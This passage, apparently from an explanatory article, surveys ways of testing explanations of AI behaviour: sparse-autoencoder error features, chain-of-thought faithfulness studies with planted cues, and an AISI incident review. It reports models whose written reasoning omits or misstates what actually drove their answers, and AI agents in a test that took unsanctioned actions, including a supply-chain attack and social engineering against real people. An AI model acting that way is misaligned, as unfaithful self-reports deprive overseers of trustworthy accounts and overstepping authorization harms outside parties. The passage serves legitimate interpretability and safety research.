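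Related concepts could also distract the agent from the true cause. In one example, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, the agent lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%. In other cases the descriptions helped, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

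This resembles the problem with the full lists of facts about the credit card, which mixed the true cause with accurate but irrelevant details. The comparison is loose because the predictors were AI agents, and none of them received a version of the output with only the relevant descriptions. People might struggle with the irrelevant descriptions even more than the agents did, or they might ignore them sooner.

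### Features that predict errors without causing them

Sparse autoencoders can also produce a list of features that tend to be active when a model is wrong. The list may not explain the errors, because the features may not cause them. In an audit titled *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether such features cause mistakes in two small Gemma models answering multiple-choice questions from eight datasets.

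The features predicted errors to some extent. But a feature might be active because the correct answer is labelled A, for example, and the model might happen to do badly on those questions. The researchers therefore ranked the features by how strongly each depended on four possible artefacts: the letter of the correct answer, the prompt's format, the order of the options, and the topic or wording. A feature failed if it ranked in the top 20% for any artefact.

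They applied this check to features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting errors. Of its 711 features, 679 (95.5%) failed. The check is strict, but this failure rate is still far above the roughly 59% expected by chance if the four rankings were unrelated (1 − 0.8⁴).

Changing a feature that had passed the check rarely corrected a mistake. Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 55 of these features and changed their strength one at a time, mostly while the model was processing the question or the options. In 41,280 trials, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. The selected features corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for randomly chosen features. The HalluSAE features shifted the model's relative scores for the answers much more, but did not correct significantly more mistakes.

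A feature that predicts errors can be a useful warning that an answer needs checking, even if it doesn't cause them. But an engineer who mistook such features for causes and tried to repair the model by adjusting them would achieve very little. Mistakes may depend on many features acting together, and changing one feature at a time would not reveal this.

### Models' reports of their own causes

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model, or to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This reasoning can leave out the main cause. In another of CHIVE's investigations, Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its chain of thought it gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator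 moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Researchers can measure precision and recall in this setting if they plant a possible cause themselves. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They asked each question with and without the cue to see whether it changed the model's answer. Recall is the share of changed answers for which the model's reasoning credited the cue. Precision is the share of answers the model credited to the cue that the cue had really changed.

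| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68% | 24% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 63% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 100% | 0.12 |

Gemini and R1 are reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length, and V3 is not. Gemini missed the professor's influence least often, but in about three quarters of the cases where it credited the professor, it would have given the same answer anyway. V3 hardly ever mentioned the professor's influence, so its perfect precision is based on a handful of cases. If Gemini had credited the professor every time, its recall would have been 100%, but its precision would have been about 6% and its F1 0.11, because the professor changed only about 6% of its answers.

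Chua and Evans counted a response as crediting the cue only if it described the cue's effect on the answer, not if it merely repeated the cue. This guards against the possibility that reasoning models credit the cue only because they write so much and mention so many factors. Asking non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors did not significantly improve their recall. Length also doesn't fully explain why models sometimes credit a cue that didn't affect their answer. Gemini wrote more than R1 with every cue, but when the cue was a black square beside one of the options, Gemini's precision was 88% and R1's was 68%.

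These percentages depend on how researchers present the hint and what they count as acknowledging it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of the cases where they had influenced it, compared with 39% in earlier work by Chen and others. The later study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

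### When always blaming the cue scores well

A model can score well on F1 by blaming the same cause every time. Karvonen and colleagues tested this kind of explanation with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, a user gave an opinion about a post and then asked a model for its verdict. The opinion changed the verdict in half of the cases and made little or no difference in the rest. The researchers then asked why the model had reached its verdict. Two Qwen models, which the researchers had trained on CHIVE's reports, explained their own verdicts, and Opus 4.8 explained the Qwen models' verdicts too.

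Precision and F1 in this table can be calculated from the two rates before them. The last column is the G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of irrelevant cues that the model did not identify as causes.

| Explainer | Blamed the opinion when it mattered | Blamed it when it did not | Precision | F1 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |
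| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 82% | 51% | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61% | 31% | 66% | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Opus has the highest F1, although it gave the user's opinion as a cause in every case, so readers can't use its explanations to tell when the opinion mattered. Only the larger Qwen model distinguished reasonably well between cases where the opinion mattered and cases where it didn't. The G-mean reflects this because a model scores zero if it always names the opinion as a cause or never does.

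*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses the G-mean to evaluate a way of training models to credit a cue only when it affected their answer. The researchers record a model's reasoning on a question with a cue, and its answer to the same question without the cue. A second model reads the reasoning and tries to predict the answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the second model predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. This penalizes reasoning that omits a cue that mattered or credits one that didn't.

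On a set of logic problems, the second model identified only 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards. It wrongly identified fewer than 3% of the other answers as influenced. Telling a model to explain its reasoning exhaustively worked much less well. On general-knowledge questions, the best of four such instructions gave a G-mean 25 points lower than training did.

The explanations did not need to be longer to improve. When Hase and Potts rewarded good reasoning without rewriting the bad examples, the average length of the reasoning rose from 137 words to 187. When they also rewrote the bad examples, the average was 133 words, and the model did better on cues it had not seen in training. So the improvement came from mentioning the right cause, not from mentioning more causes.

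The training helped much more with some kinds of cause than with others. It improved the results by 35 points for planted cues, but by only 2 points when the second model had to predict answers to more general variations of a question. It also helped little when the cue counted against an answer instead of for one. A model that reports planted cues well may therefore still explain an ordinary mistake poorly.

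Karvonen and colleagues gave explanations from their trained Qwen models to other models, which had to predict the effects of prompt edits. The explanations sounded confident, but the specific causes they gave were often wrong. They helped the weakest predictors but hurt the strongest, which did better with the conversation alone. Because the readers were AI models, the result only suggests that people who understand a system well might also do better without such an explanation.

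A model's report would deserve extra weight if the model had information about itself that outsiders lack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models do, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. The models they trained to explain their own workings were generally better at it than other models trained to explain those same workings, even when the other models were more capable. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two models on the same data about themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear when the behaviour is more varied.

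### Testing the causes of a real incident

Investigators can also use counterfactual tests after a real incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, detected unusual data transfers during a routine test of cyber skills. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters.

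AISI soon offered several possible causes. According to the news site Cyber Daily, it had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more creative and more transgressive approaches. The testers had also not told the agents to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access or information. AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave well, needed that instruction. Either explanation could be right, but a factor can be plausible without having made a difference.

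In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other programs depend on). Researchers could test each cause AISI had suggested earlier by replaying the scenario with one condition changed.

For example, investigators could give the agents a task that has a solution and change nothing else. If attacks became much rarer, the faulty task would be a true cause. Investigators could also keep the faulty task and add an instruction to avoid social engineering. If the agents attacked just as often, the missing instruction would seem extraneous, and adding it would not be an effective repair.

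Investigators who change one condition at a time could still miss a cause. If the faulty task and the missing instruction were each enough to produce an attack, correcting only one would not prevent it, just as removing one of the two crates would not save the van. The investigators would have to correct both at once to see a difference.
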